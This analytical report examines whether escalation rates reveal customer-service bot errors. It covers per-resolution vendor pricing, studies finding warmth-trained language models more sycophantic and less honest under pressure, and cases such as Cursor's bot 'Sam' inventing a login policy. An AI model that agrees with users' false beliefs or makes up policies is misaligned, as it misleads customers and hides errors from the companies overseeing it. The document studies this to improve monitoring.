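The tool was less useful when customers complained repeatedly about the same thing. In one case, the company kept sending a customer the wrong meals because it had opened a new fulfilment centre. The agent could explain this and offer credit, but the customer replied that it was "not a solution". Across repeat complaints, the tool helped agents give much more information and show slightly more empathy, but it didn't help them offer more solutions. According to the Harvard summary, these customers' mood barely improved. The estimates in the appendices are slightly more favourable, with a gain of about 0.26 points compared with 0.41 for customers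 who wanted to cancel a subscription, but they are too uncertain to show that repeat complaints did worse.

Newer assistants might do better if they can find the cause of a problem as well as suggest what to say. The assistant in *Generative AI in Action*, the other Alibaba trial, offers agents a diagnosis and a proposed solution. But an assistant that works through chat still can't fix problems in the business itself, such as a badly run warehouse.

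Some of the meal company's customers had already dealt with a chatbot that misunderstood them. When an AI-assisted agent then replied very quickly, they suspected that they were still talking to a bot. They were partly right, since software had suggested some of the agent's words. Slower replies helped to rebuild trust and improve the customers' mood.

Agents also relied less on the tool in these chats. The share of suggestions they sent word for word was 1.8 percentage points lower after a chatbot misunderstanding. Agents may have lost confidence in AI themselves, or guessed that the customer would want something that sounded less automatic. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the measure leaves out suggestions agents edited before sending.

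Customers also care about how the handover happens. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) distinguishes a warm transfer, in which the first agent helps the customer move to the next one, from a cold transfer, in which the next agent receives no context. In an online survey, customers said they strongly disliked cold transfers. The survey measured attitudes rather than behaviour, but the dislike is easy to understand, since a cold transfer can force customers to explain their problem again.

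The appendices suggest telling customers, after a chatbot fails, that a human agent is handling the conversation and that AI only offers suggestions. This would address their suspicion directly without making them wait longer for a reply, but the experiment did not test it.

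## Does a conversation that ends without escalation mean the problem was solved?

A conversation that ends without escalation does not necessarily mean the problem was solved. A customer who leaves with a wrong answer can look the same in a company's records as one who leaves with a right answer, because neither asks for a person. Customers at Alibaba gave low ratings to the chats that never reached a person. Yet several vendors count a customer's silence as a solved problem, and some charge for it.

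### Getting paid when the customer goes quiet

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its bot, Fin, resolves. Fin's pricing page describes two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer answers the bot's last reply with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help, and 24 hours of silence is enough to count. Intercom also charges when a customer leaves frustrated with the answer, but not when the customer asks for a person.

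If the Taobao refund customer had been talking to Fin and had closed the window after reading that there was no issue with the refund, the shop would have paid 99 cents for that reply, even though the customer was still 55 short.

Salesforce has a similar rule for its Help Agent. Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, asked Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive, whether a conversation counts as a success if the customer closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied that only what happens in the conversation matters, and that "we have no visibility into why or what they do next". This customer has chosen what Hirschman calls exit, and the company they left may owe Salesforce $2 for the conversation.

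Zendesk is more careful. After 72 hours of silence, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the customer got a satisfactory answer.

| Bot | Silence needed | What the vendor calls it | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom's Fin, by chat or email | 24 hours | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Salesforce's Help Agent | 2 hours by message, 10 minutes by phone | Resolution | $2 |
| Zendesk's AI agents | 72 hours, then the language model's check | Verified resolution if it passes, contained resolution if it fails | Verified resolutions only |

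Zendesk's check should catch a bot that ignored the question. It would be less likely to catch the error in the refund case, where the conversation contains a clear question and a confident answer. To find the missing service fee, the checker would need the order records as well as the conversation.

Intercom has safeguards too. Fin escalates by default when it detects frustration, and Intercom doesn't charge for the escalation. Intercom also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but as written, this rule doesn't cover someone who phones instead or writes to an ombudsman.

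A conversation can count as resolved even if the customer asked for a person. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* describes a setting that makes the bot collect information before a handover. If a customer asks for a person but gives up when the bot asks for more details, Intercom counts a resolution and charges for it. On the phone, Intercom charges $1.99 once a caller has heard at least one answer and the call has ended "for any reason", which seems to include calls cut off by a bad connection.

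In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's user forum, one business reported 40 tickets over four weeks, 16 of them "resolved by Fin". After reading the conversations, it judged that Fin had not solved nine of the 16, which would cut the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip). A few tickets from one dissatisfied business are weak evidence of Fin's usual performance.

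Resolution rates can also change when the service hasn't. Until May 2026, Zendesk's automated resolution rate included only verified resolutions. It now includes contained ones too, and Zendesk tells companies in *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) that their rate may go up as a result. Suppose 1,000 conversations consist of 450 verified resolutions, 150 contained ones, 300 escalations and 100 in which the bot did nothing useful. The old formula gives 45% and the new one 60%. Zendesk is recalculating up to two years of past data, so charts should stay consistent, but a manager who compares the new rate with last year's printed report will see an increase caused only by the new formula.

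In *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters*, Zendesk complains that the market's definition of resolution "varies wildly" and warns against "scaling false success". Zendesk competes with Intercom and has its own product to sell, but the warning is still good, and it also applies to Zendesk's new headline rate.

### What the payment rewards

In *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67% across more than 7,000 teams and presents its pricing as a way to tie its revenue to Fin's performance. Salesforce reports that its bot resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its help site. Under the definitions above, both figures could include customers who gave up.

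Paying per resolution gives a vendor a good reason to make its bot solve more problems. But the vendor earns the same 99 cents whether the customer leaves satisfied or gives up, and nothing if the customer asks for a human. A vendor would therefore earn more if a friendlier bot kept customers from asking, though this doesn't show that any vendor makes its bot friendlier for that reason.

Intercom weakened the incentive slightly in 2026 when it began charging for some handovers. If a company designs a procedure to end with a handover to a person, such as sending a disputed payment to an employee for approval, Intercom now gets $0.99 for completing it, but it still gets nothing for a handover that the customer demands.

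Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* lists separate rates for confirmed and assumed resolutions, so companies that buy Fin can see more than the headline rate. The confirmed rate is better evidence, but it isn't proof, because customers also say "Ok thanks" out of politeness or when they believe a wrong answer. If a humanlike style makes people more polite, it could raise the confirmed rate without solving any more problems, though nobody appears to have tested this.

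### How many unhappy customers say nothing?

In the European Commission's *Consumer conditions survey* (2025), 17% of people across the EU had experienced a problem and acted on it, while 6% had experienced one and done nothing. So about a quarter of those with a problem took no action. The reasons they could choose from included uncertainty about their rights and an earlier complaint that had failed.

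*AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (Qualtrics, 2025), a survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries, suggests that companies don't hear directly about most bad experiences. Only 29% of customers told the company directly after a bad experience, and 30% said nothing at all. Customers cut their spending after 47% of bad experiences. Qualtrics sells software for measuring what customers think, so it benefits when companies worry about customers who don't complain.

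The two surveys are compatible, since a "problem" may be more serious than a "bad experience" and the Commission counted any action to solve the problem, not just telling the company. Both surveys rely on people's memories rather than observed behaviour, and neither compared bot styles.

Some American data point the other way. EMARKETER's *Retailers can't afford complacency as consumer strain tests loyalty* reports that a record 17.5% of US customers raised an issue directly with a business in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15.1% a year earlier. This is a share of all customers, so it can rise even if a smaller share of unhappy customers complains. For example, if 50 customers in 100 have a problem one year and 15 complain, and the next year 60 have a problem and 17 complain, the share of unhappy customers who complain falls from 30% to about 28%. Still, the American figures are hard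 to reconcile with a general decline in complaining.

Complaining also takes effort, according to 68% of people in CCMC's *2025 National Customer Rage Study* (2025). CCMC advises companies on customer care, so it too has something to gain from alarming numbers. It found that 77% of customers had a problem in the past year, compared with 23% in the EU survey, which shows how much the totals depend on the method. AZ Big Media's *Customer rage hits record levels, ASU research shows* reports that 45% of complainants in the 1,000-person survey mainly used digital channels and 33% used the phone. If a complaint typed into a chat window reaches a bot first, what the company learns about it depends on what the bot does next.

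Consumer Scotland, a public body, found that the groups most likely to have a consumer problem were often the least likely to act on it. If the same is true of problems with bots, unreported errors may fall most heavily on the people least able to cope with them, and a company that learns only from complaints will mostly fix the problems of its more confident customers.

All these surveys miss people who don't know that anything went wrong. CTSI, the professional body for British trading standards officers, makes this point about a government survey of consumer harm.

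### Customers who want a person and can't get one

Other customers do try to escalate. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey of 1,001 American adults in which more than half said they had tried to get around a bot. Of those, 43.9% had shouted "human" or "person" down the phone, and 17% had sworn. Parloa, which commissioned the survey, sells AI service agents, so it has an interest in making existing bots look bad, though less of one in showing that people dislike bots in general. Respondents were reporting their own behavior, and they weren't asked whether the bot's manner made any difference.

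When a company gives customers no way to reach a person, blocked customers count as successes in the containment rate, and they may complain to somebody else. The China Consumers Association reported a notable increase in complaints about AI, including AI customer service, in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026). Its total caseload fell by 1.01% over the same period, to 985,928. China Daily gives no count of the AI complaints, so the rise could be from a small base. It could also reflect wider use of bots rather than worse bots.

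In one case, a smart door lock failed and locked a family with a six-month-old baby out of their home. The mother called the manufacturer's hotline, reached only an AI system with no option to speak to a person, waited about 50 minutes and paid for a locksmith. In another case, a man who had bought the wrong regional version of a game pack got only automated replies and could not find a person to refund him.

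In the third case, a bot told a used-car buyer that the total price included the transfer and registration fees, so he paid a deposit. He learned otherwise only when a salesperson asked him for another 1,000 yuan (about $148). If the salesperson had covered the fee without mentioning it, the buyer and the dealer's managers might never have found out that the bot was wrong. In the same article, the lawyer Li Ya warned against judging AI service by its automated resolution rate alone.

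### What an escalation count is made of

A little arithmetic shows how escalations can fall while errors increase. It needs five quantities:

- N, the number of conversations.
- e, the share in which the bot makes an error.
- d, the chance that the customer notices an error.
- r, the chance that a customer who notices an error escalates.
- b, the chance that a conversation without an error escalates anyway, perhaps because company policy requires a person to approve a large refund.

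The bot makes errors in N·e conversations. Customers notice N·e·d of these errors and escalate N·e·d·r of them. That leaves N·(1−e) conversations without an error, of which N·(1−e)·b escalate. Adding the two kinds of escalation gives:

escalations = N[e·d·r + (1−e)·b]

Escalation sensitivity is therefore N·e·d·r ÷ N·e, which simplifies to d·r. If nobody complains by another route, the number of silent errors is N·e·(1−d·r).

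The formula assumes that an error leads to escalation only if the customer notices it. Where monitoring programs or supervisors also catch errors, as at Alibaba, the only change needed is to replace d·r with the overall chance that an error leads to escalation, no matter who or what catches it.

In the invented example below, b is zero, so every escalation follows an error.

| | Plain bot | Warm bot |
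|---|---|---|
| Conversations (N) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 6% |
| Chance of noticing an error (d) | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of escalating once noticed (r) | 30% | 20% |
| Errors | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Errors that customers notice | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Escalations | 900 | 600 |
| Silent errors | 4,100 | 5,400 |
| Escalation sensitivity | 18% | 10% |

Escalations fall by a third, but silent errors rise by almost a third. Of the 1,300 extra silent errors, 1,000 come from the warm bot's higher error rate and 300 from the drop in escalations. A manager who used escalations to measure errors would wrongly conclude that errors had fallen by a third.

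The vendor would also do slightly better with the warm bot, earning $297 more at $0.99 for each conversation that doesn't escalate. The company would pay $5,346 for wrong answers alone.

The proposed effects of humanlike style would change different terms in the formula. Politeness, leniency and feeling heard would lower r, because customers would see the error but let it go, while disappointment and blame would raise r. Misplaced trust would lower d. Irritation at a bot's sympathy could raise b, because customers can feel it even when the bot has made no error.

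The value of r also depends on the type of error. A customer whom the bot refunds twice may notice at once but say nothing in order to keep the money, so r could be close to zero for errors in the customer's favour. A company that relied on escalations to find errors would hear mostly about those that cost its customers money.

### When fewer escalations are good news

A real company's b is above zero, and it can be large if the bot often hands conversations to a person because its confidence is low, as Lisa did at the telecom company. Some customers also ask for a person out of habit. If a friendlier greeting persuades them to try the bot and it answers correctly, b falls and the company saves money without missing any more errors.

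If the plain bot's b is 4%, it produces 4,700 escalations, of which 900 follow an error and 3,800 don't. The table shows three changes that would each reduce the total to about 4,360.

| What changes | Escalations | Errors | Silent errors | Escalation sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain bot) | 4,700 | 5,000 | 4,100 | 18% |
| Only b falls, to 3.64% | 4,360 | 5,000 | 4,100 | 18% |
| Only e falls, to 2.57% | 4,360 | 2,570 | 2,110 | 18% |
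| e, d and r change to the warm bot's values | 4,360 | 6,000 | 5,400 | 10% |

When only b falls, customers escalate as many errors as before, and those errors make up a slightly larger share of what reaches staff. When only e falls, the bot has improved and makes far fewer silent errors. The warm bot's changes produce the same escalation rate, but with 1,300 more silent errors than the plain bot.

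The other escalations also make the harm harder to notice. The warm bot's changes cut escalations by a third when b is zero, which might prompt someone to ask why, but by only 7% when b is 4%, which could be mistaken for normal month-to-month variation.

The difference does show up in the conversations that nobody escalated. If employees checked 1,000 of them at random, they would find about 43 errors on average if only b had fallen, 22 if only e had fallen, and 56 with the warm bot. In a sample that small, chance could easily hide the difference between 43 and 56, so the company would need to check several thousand conversations to be reasonably sure which case it was seeing.

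## Do warm, humanlike bots make more errors, or make errors harder to notice?

In the last example, we assumed that the warm bot made more errors than the plain one and that its customers noticed fewer of them. Researchers have tested the first assumption fairly thoroughly, though they disagree about what causes the extra errors. There is much less evidence for the second.

### Training models to sound warmer

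*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) compares the errors five language models made before and after they were trained to write more warmly. The models were GPT-4o and four smaller ones from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained models on the rewritten replies using supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to write replies like the examples. They scored a text's warmth by comparing how likely it was to follow phrases such as "My friend said" versus "The stranger said". Human raters agreed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

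An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions. GPT-4o had to preserve every factual detail, but also validate the user's feelings and write as if to "a trusted friend". That calls for a lot of expressed empathy and casual wording, so the results don't apply directly to a plain-spoken bot that merely has a human name.

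The researchers asked the models 500 questions on each of three subjects (general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine) and 125 questions that invited them to promote conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marking. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

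The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives an example on its project page. Most models will confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

The researchers also added a sentence to each question, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer. The figures below are averages across models and tasks.

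| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Much of the research on service bots concerns angry customers, but anger made no significant difference to the gap. If the same holds in customer service, a bot's warmth is more likely to cause a wrong answer for someone who writes that they are heartbroken about a lost parcel than for someone who swears at the bot. The heartbroken customer may also be less likely to complain, since Crolic and colleagues argue that anger, unlike sadness, pushes people to assign blame.

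On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was about seven percentage points higher on average than the original models'. Because the original models made few errors on some tasks, this amounts to an average relative increase of about 60%. The paper's summary gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in the press release that warm chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate". Those figures presumably describe the worst combinations of model and question.

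### Is warmth really to blame?

Retraining a model on almost anything can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for other effects of the retraining. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

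The most informative check used the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Three of the models trained on these had error rates between 13 percentage points lower and three points higher than the originals, so retraining alone didn't seem to explain the warm models' extra errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the comparison also needs a model trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. This is a good objection. If retraining lowered accuracy by five points and a cold style raised it by five, the cold model would look undamaged, and we would wrongly blame warmth for a loss caused by retraining itself.

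They rebuilt the training set at about ten times the size and trained three small models on it. The table averages their scores on the three question sets that both teams used, which cover general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine.

| Model | Before retraining | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 54% | 58% |

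Most of the loss occurred without any added warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the mostly single questions in the tests.

Shi and colleagues' retraining also seems to have done more general damage than the Oxford team's. On a mathematics test, Llama's score fell from 39% to 25% after training on the original replies, and DeepSeek's fell from 82% to 55%. The Oxford team's warm models kept their scores on the same test. When retraining does that much damage, a smaller effect of warmth is hard to see. All three of Shi and colleagues' models were also about the size of the model the Oxford team found most fragile. Their results show that retraining can cause this kind of harm without warmth, but they don't rule out a separate effect of warmth in larger models.

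A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warm training can make models less honest under pressure. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Scores for general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine stayed within three points of where they started, which supports the researchers' explanation. But all three models scored lower on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Llama fell from 50% to 27%, Qwen from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek from 68% to 55%.

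Another version of the training used warmth only for emotional support and a direct, firm or professional tone for everything else. These models scored 42%, 51% and 62% for honesty, in every case better than the uniformly warm ones. This time the researchers didn't test a version without a set tone, so we can't tell how much of the fall in honesty came from warmth itself. Still, a company might reasonably let its bot sympathize about a lost parcel but use a matter-of-fact tone when discussing the refund.

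The two teams' findings on emotion also differ. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. General-knowledge scores fell by about four points for the ordinary Llama and DeepSeek models, five points for the warm Llama and one point for the warm DeepSeek. So emotion didn't consistently hurt the warm models more, whereas it did in the Oxford study. But these scores are averages across four emotions, and sadness stood out in the Oxford results.

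### Asking for warmth instead of training it

A company can also make a bot warmer by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the customer's first message. This is much easier than retraining and seems to do less harm on average, but the effect is inconsistent.

When Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of their models the warmth instructions as a system prompt, accuracy often fell, though less sharply and less consistently than after training. It fell most when users stated a wrong belief, by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama.

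In Shi and colleagues' tests, a similar prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's general-knowledge score from 73% to 62%. A prompt that asked for warmth only when the user's message was emotional avoided the loss. The warm prompt cut Llama's medical-reasoning score from 43% to 22% but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because such detailed instructions happened to help it reason. A company can't predict from these results how adding a line about being caring will affect its own bot. It would have to run the same customer questions with and without the line and count the errors.

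Questions about history or medicine are also only a rough guide to the errors a bot would make when handling refunds. The tested models answered from memory, whereas a service bot can often look up the order and the policy. Looking these up should prevent many factual mistakes, but it may do less to stop a bot from agreeing that a customer deserves an exception the policy doesn't allow.

### Sympathy without agreement

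Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with a false belief. It is easy to confuse with empathy because both make a reply pleasant. But a bot can show empathy without sycophancy, for example by writing "Three weeks is a long time to wait, and I'm sorry" and still explaining that the refund is correct.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In each conversation, a simulated user sent five messages and kept pushing for a particular answer. Another language model then judged whether the tested model had given in and, as a separate score, whether it had acknowledged what the user felt.

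With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it. Seven of the eight were rarely cold, failing to respond properly to the user's feelings in at most 5.5% of the conversations that tested this. Of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a company that tests its bot with single questions would miss most of them.

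The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate dropped from 64% to 7%, but its rate of cold or dismissive replies rose from 5.5% to 42%. The other models also became less sycophantic and colder, though some became only slightly colder. A third prompt kept the accuracy rules and asked for proportionate warmth. It brought Gemini's sycophancy rate down to 25%, with almost no cold replies, and lowered GPT-6-Astra's from 27% to 8%.

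An instruction can therefore do much to separate warmth from agreement. In the four models that got both prompts, sycophancy was still 5 to 18 points higher with the warm, accurate prompt than with the purely accurate one. Warmth could explain that gap, although the prompts differed in other ways too. The researchers also tuned the third prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may do worse elsewhere. The conversations were simulated and covered everyday problems, and the models weren't acting as a company's representative.

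### Trusting a bot more and catching fewer of its errors

All of that concerns how many errors a bot makes, not whether customers notice them. Experiments that measure how much people say they trust a system only partly answer the second question.

In the *Believing Anthropomorphism* experiment, where adding speech raised accuracy ratings, everyone got the same answers to the same 20 questions. The opening line was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and the word "I" appeared nowhere else.

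Using "I" made answers seem more accurate and less risky only when the subject was medication. On careers it had the opposite effect. Neither the voice nor "I" changed how trustworthy people found the system overall, and neither by itself changed whether they said they would check the answers against another source. If people plan to check as much as before, they may not miss many more errors, even if they rate the answers as somewhat more accurate. But people only reported their opinions and intentions, and nobody counted how many actually checked.

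Customers who trust a bot more may catch fewer of its errors, but not necessarily. Suppose a bot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and customers using the plain version doubt 30 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Adding a voice reduces the number of doubted answers from 35 to 22. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Right answers doubted | Wrong answers doubted |
|---|---|---|
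| Plain bot | 30 | 5 |
| Bot with a voice, first possibility | 17 | 5 |
| Bot with a voice, second possibility | 20 | 2 |

In the first case, the voice reduces customers' needless worry, and they catch as many errors as before. In the second, they miss three more errors. A survey of trust could give the same result in both cases.

To tell whether warm, humanlike bots make more errors or make errors harder to notice, researchers have to plant wrong answers and count how many people accept them. The picture-labelling experiment by Li and colleagues suited this test because its bot suggested the same eight wrong labels whatever its style. A similar experiment could compare how often people overruled "Jamie" and "AI-Bot-002". The result is hard to predict, since people in the Georgia Tech research were more likely to obey the robotic-sounding AI.

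A warm bot's errors could also be harder to notice if more of them confirm what the customer already believes. Suppose a customer writes, "I've got 60 days to send this back, haven't I?" when the limit is 30. If the bot agrees, the customer has no reason to doubt the answer. If it wrongly says 14 days, the customer will probably object. The Oxford results suggest that warm training produces more errors that agree with a customer's mistaken belief. The chance of noticing an error, d in the earlier formula, could then fall even if customers were as alert as before.

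### Air Canada and the 90-day promise

Two well-documented cases show how errors came to light after customers had believed them. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, gives dates for most of the events in the first case.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The bot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline didn't allow claims after the trip, and the bot's message linked to a page with the correct rule.

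Moffatt believed the bot and booked a full-price flight the same day. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day and spoke to an employee, who said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about claims after travel. Speaking to a person did not correct the bot's error, because the call was about the price.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the following months. Employees said the airline didn't accept such claims. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the bot's answer. On 8 February, 89 days after the bot gave the wrong answer, an employee admitted that it had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the bot.

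The airline still didn't pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". On 14 February 2024, 15 months after the chat, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of bot it used, and the ruling doesn't describe the bot's manner, so the case isn't evidence about language models or humanlike style. It does show that a customer may believe a bot on a company's website even if the bot isn't especially charming. The tribunal found it reasonable that Moffatt hadn't checked one part of the site against another.

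### Cursor and a bot called Sam

The second case moved much faster. In April 2025, Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, was logging customers out when they switched between devices. A support bot called "Sam" made up a login policy to explain this. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that customers who asked for help got an email from Sam saying that the logouts were "expected behavior" under the new policy. eWeek quoted the email as saying that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

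A customer posted the story on Reddit and Hacker News. Many readers believed the policy was real and were furious, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy, that an AI support bot had given an incorrect response, and that the company was investigating a bug. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, reports that the correction took three hours.

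Some customers had a better explanation than Sam did. In the Cursor forum post *Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, one user described a single login that created more than ten sessions and forced another device off, and asked whether this was a known bug. In another thread, *Auto logout frequently*, a user traced the fault to particular versions of the program. These users were software developers investigating a software problem, and few people with a puzzling phone bill could do the same.

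In that second thread, a reply on the company's behalf said it was "true you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time", and blamed the logouts on unintended side effects of a recent change. Allowing one machine at a time isn't the same as allowing one device per subscription, but a customer could easily confuse the two. It's unclear whether the reply came before or after Sam's email. If it came first, the bot may have distorted something the company was already telling people rather than invented a policy from nothing, and an employee who reviewed the email might not have spotted the mistake at once.

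Sam had a human name, and critics quoted by Goldman said the company hadn't told customers that Sam was a bot. There was no plainly labelled bot to compare Sam with, so the case can't show whether the name or any lack of disclosure made the false policy more believable, and customers may simply believe official emails.

### Why these two errors came to light

In both cases the customer believed the bot, but the error still came to light. In Moffatt's case, this happened because employees refused to pay money the bot had promised. Cursor's customers disliked the false policy so much that they protested in public. Nothing in either account suggests that the company had found the mistake through its own checks.

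A wrong answer that mildly disappoints one customer may never be challenged. If the Air Canada bot had told Moffatt that there was no bereavement discount, Moffatt might have paid full price or stayed at home, and no employee would have had a claim to reject. The Taobao customer's missing 55 was this type of error, and a worker found it by taking over the chat and checking.

We know about Moffatt and Sam only because somebody complained, so the cases can't show how many errors draw no complaint. If only one customer takes a company to a tribunal over a bot's wrong answer, the public record looks the same whether the bot gave that answer to one person or to 500.

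## How can escalation rates be monitored as a safety signal?

Estimating how many errors go unreported requires finding errors without relying on the reports. Medical researchers have done this for decades by searching patients' records for injuries, then checking how many led to a claim, a complaint or a side-effect report. None of this work involved bots, but it gives a rough idea of how much a company can learn from escalations and what it has to measure separately.

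### How well complaints track medical errors

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) looked for negligent injuries in the medical records of 31,429 randomly sampled patients from New York State hospitals in 1984, then matched the patients with statewide malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients with a negligent injury, eight had filed a claim, or about 1.5% after weighting (confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

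Few negligent injuries led to claims, and most of the claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not class as negligent injuries. The statewide ratio of 7.6 negligent injuries per claim therefore does not mean that about one in eight led to a claim. Similarly, a company that found 760 errors and 100 escalations could not conclude that customers had escalated 13% of the errors, because many of those 100 customers might have wanted a person for some other reason.

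Suing a hospital takes far more effort than typing "agent", so 1.5% is probably much too low for a service bot. *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events* reports a population survey in Tromsø, Norway, that covered easier ways to complain. Of the 1,116 people who believed that medical care had harmed them, about 41% had considered complaining, 28% had complained orally and 11% in writing. If customers behave similarly, a company will receive many more requests for a person than formal complaints. The survey relies on people's recollections, though, and leaves out anyone who never realised that something had gone wrong.

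People are more likely to complain when harm is serious. *Relationship Between Complaints and Quality of Care in New Zealand* (Bismark, Brennan and Paterson, 2006) compared injuries in hospital records with complaints to the national health commissioner. Of all injuries from medical care, 0.4% led to a complaint, compared with 4% of serious, preventable ones. The odds of a complaint were 11 times higher after a serious permanent injury than after a temporary one, and 18 times higher after a death. Elderly, poor and Pacific patients were less likely to complain.

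Professionals also leave many problems unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared side effects found through intensive monitoring with those in official reporting systems. The median share that went unreported was 94%. For serious reactions, the median was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospital studies. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, only 4% of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. A company therefore can't safely assume that employees who take over a chat will record what the bot got wrong.

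Reporting rates also vary by problem. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared British side-effect reports with hospital admissions for 20 types of reaction. Reports ranged from 0% to 130% of admissions, depending on the reaction. A figure above 100% suggests that the two sets of records classified cases differently. So if a bot had twice as many escalations about refunds as about deliveries, that wouldn't mean it made twice as many refund errors.

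Complaints can still help decide where to look. *Use of Unsolicited Patient Observations to Identify Surgeons With Increased Risk* (2017) followed 32,125 patients at seven US medical centres. Patients whose surgeon was in the top quarter for complaints over the previous two years had a 13.9% higher rate of complications than those whose surgeon was in the bottom quarter. This difference is relative, so if 10 in 100 patients in the bottom group had a complication, about 11 in 100 in the top group would.

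Complaints have a much stronger link with lawsuits. Vanderbilt University's medical centre reported on a study of 645 doctors over six years, in which 10% drew half the complaints. Surgeons with two or more malpractice suits averaged 35.1 complaints, compared with 6.1 for those with none. But a lawsuit is a kind of complaint, so a brusque surgeon could attract both without operating any worse. The surgical-complications study is better evidence about harm because patients' opinions of the surgeon didn't determine who counted as having a complication.

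### When AI writes the complaint

The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. According to *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), reports to the city of Boston rose by 33% when it introduced an app for reporting problems, though the condition of the streets presumably hadn't worsened by that much. Language models now make it easier to write a detailed complaint to almost anyone.

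Several bodies that handle complaints have noticed an increase that may be linked to AI. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reported that complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. The ombudsman's figures also reflect housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from AI. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) described a similar surge in Ireland, where the commissioners asked people to "submit something short and to the point". *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reported that a Welsh council saw more complaints to its social services that were probably written with AI.

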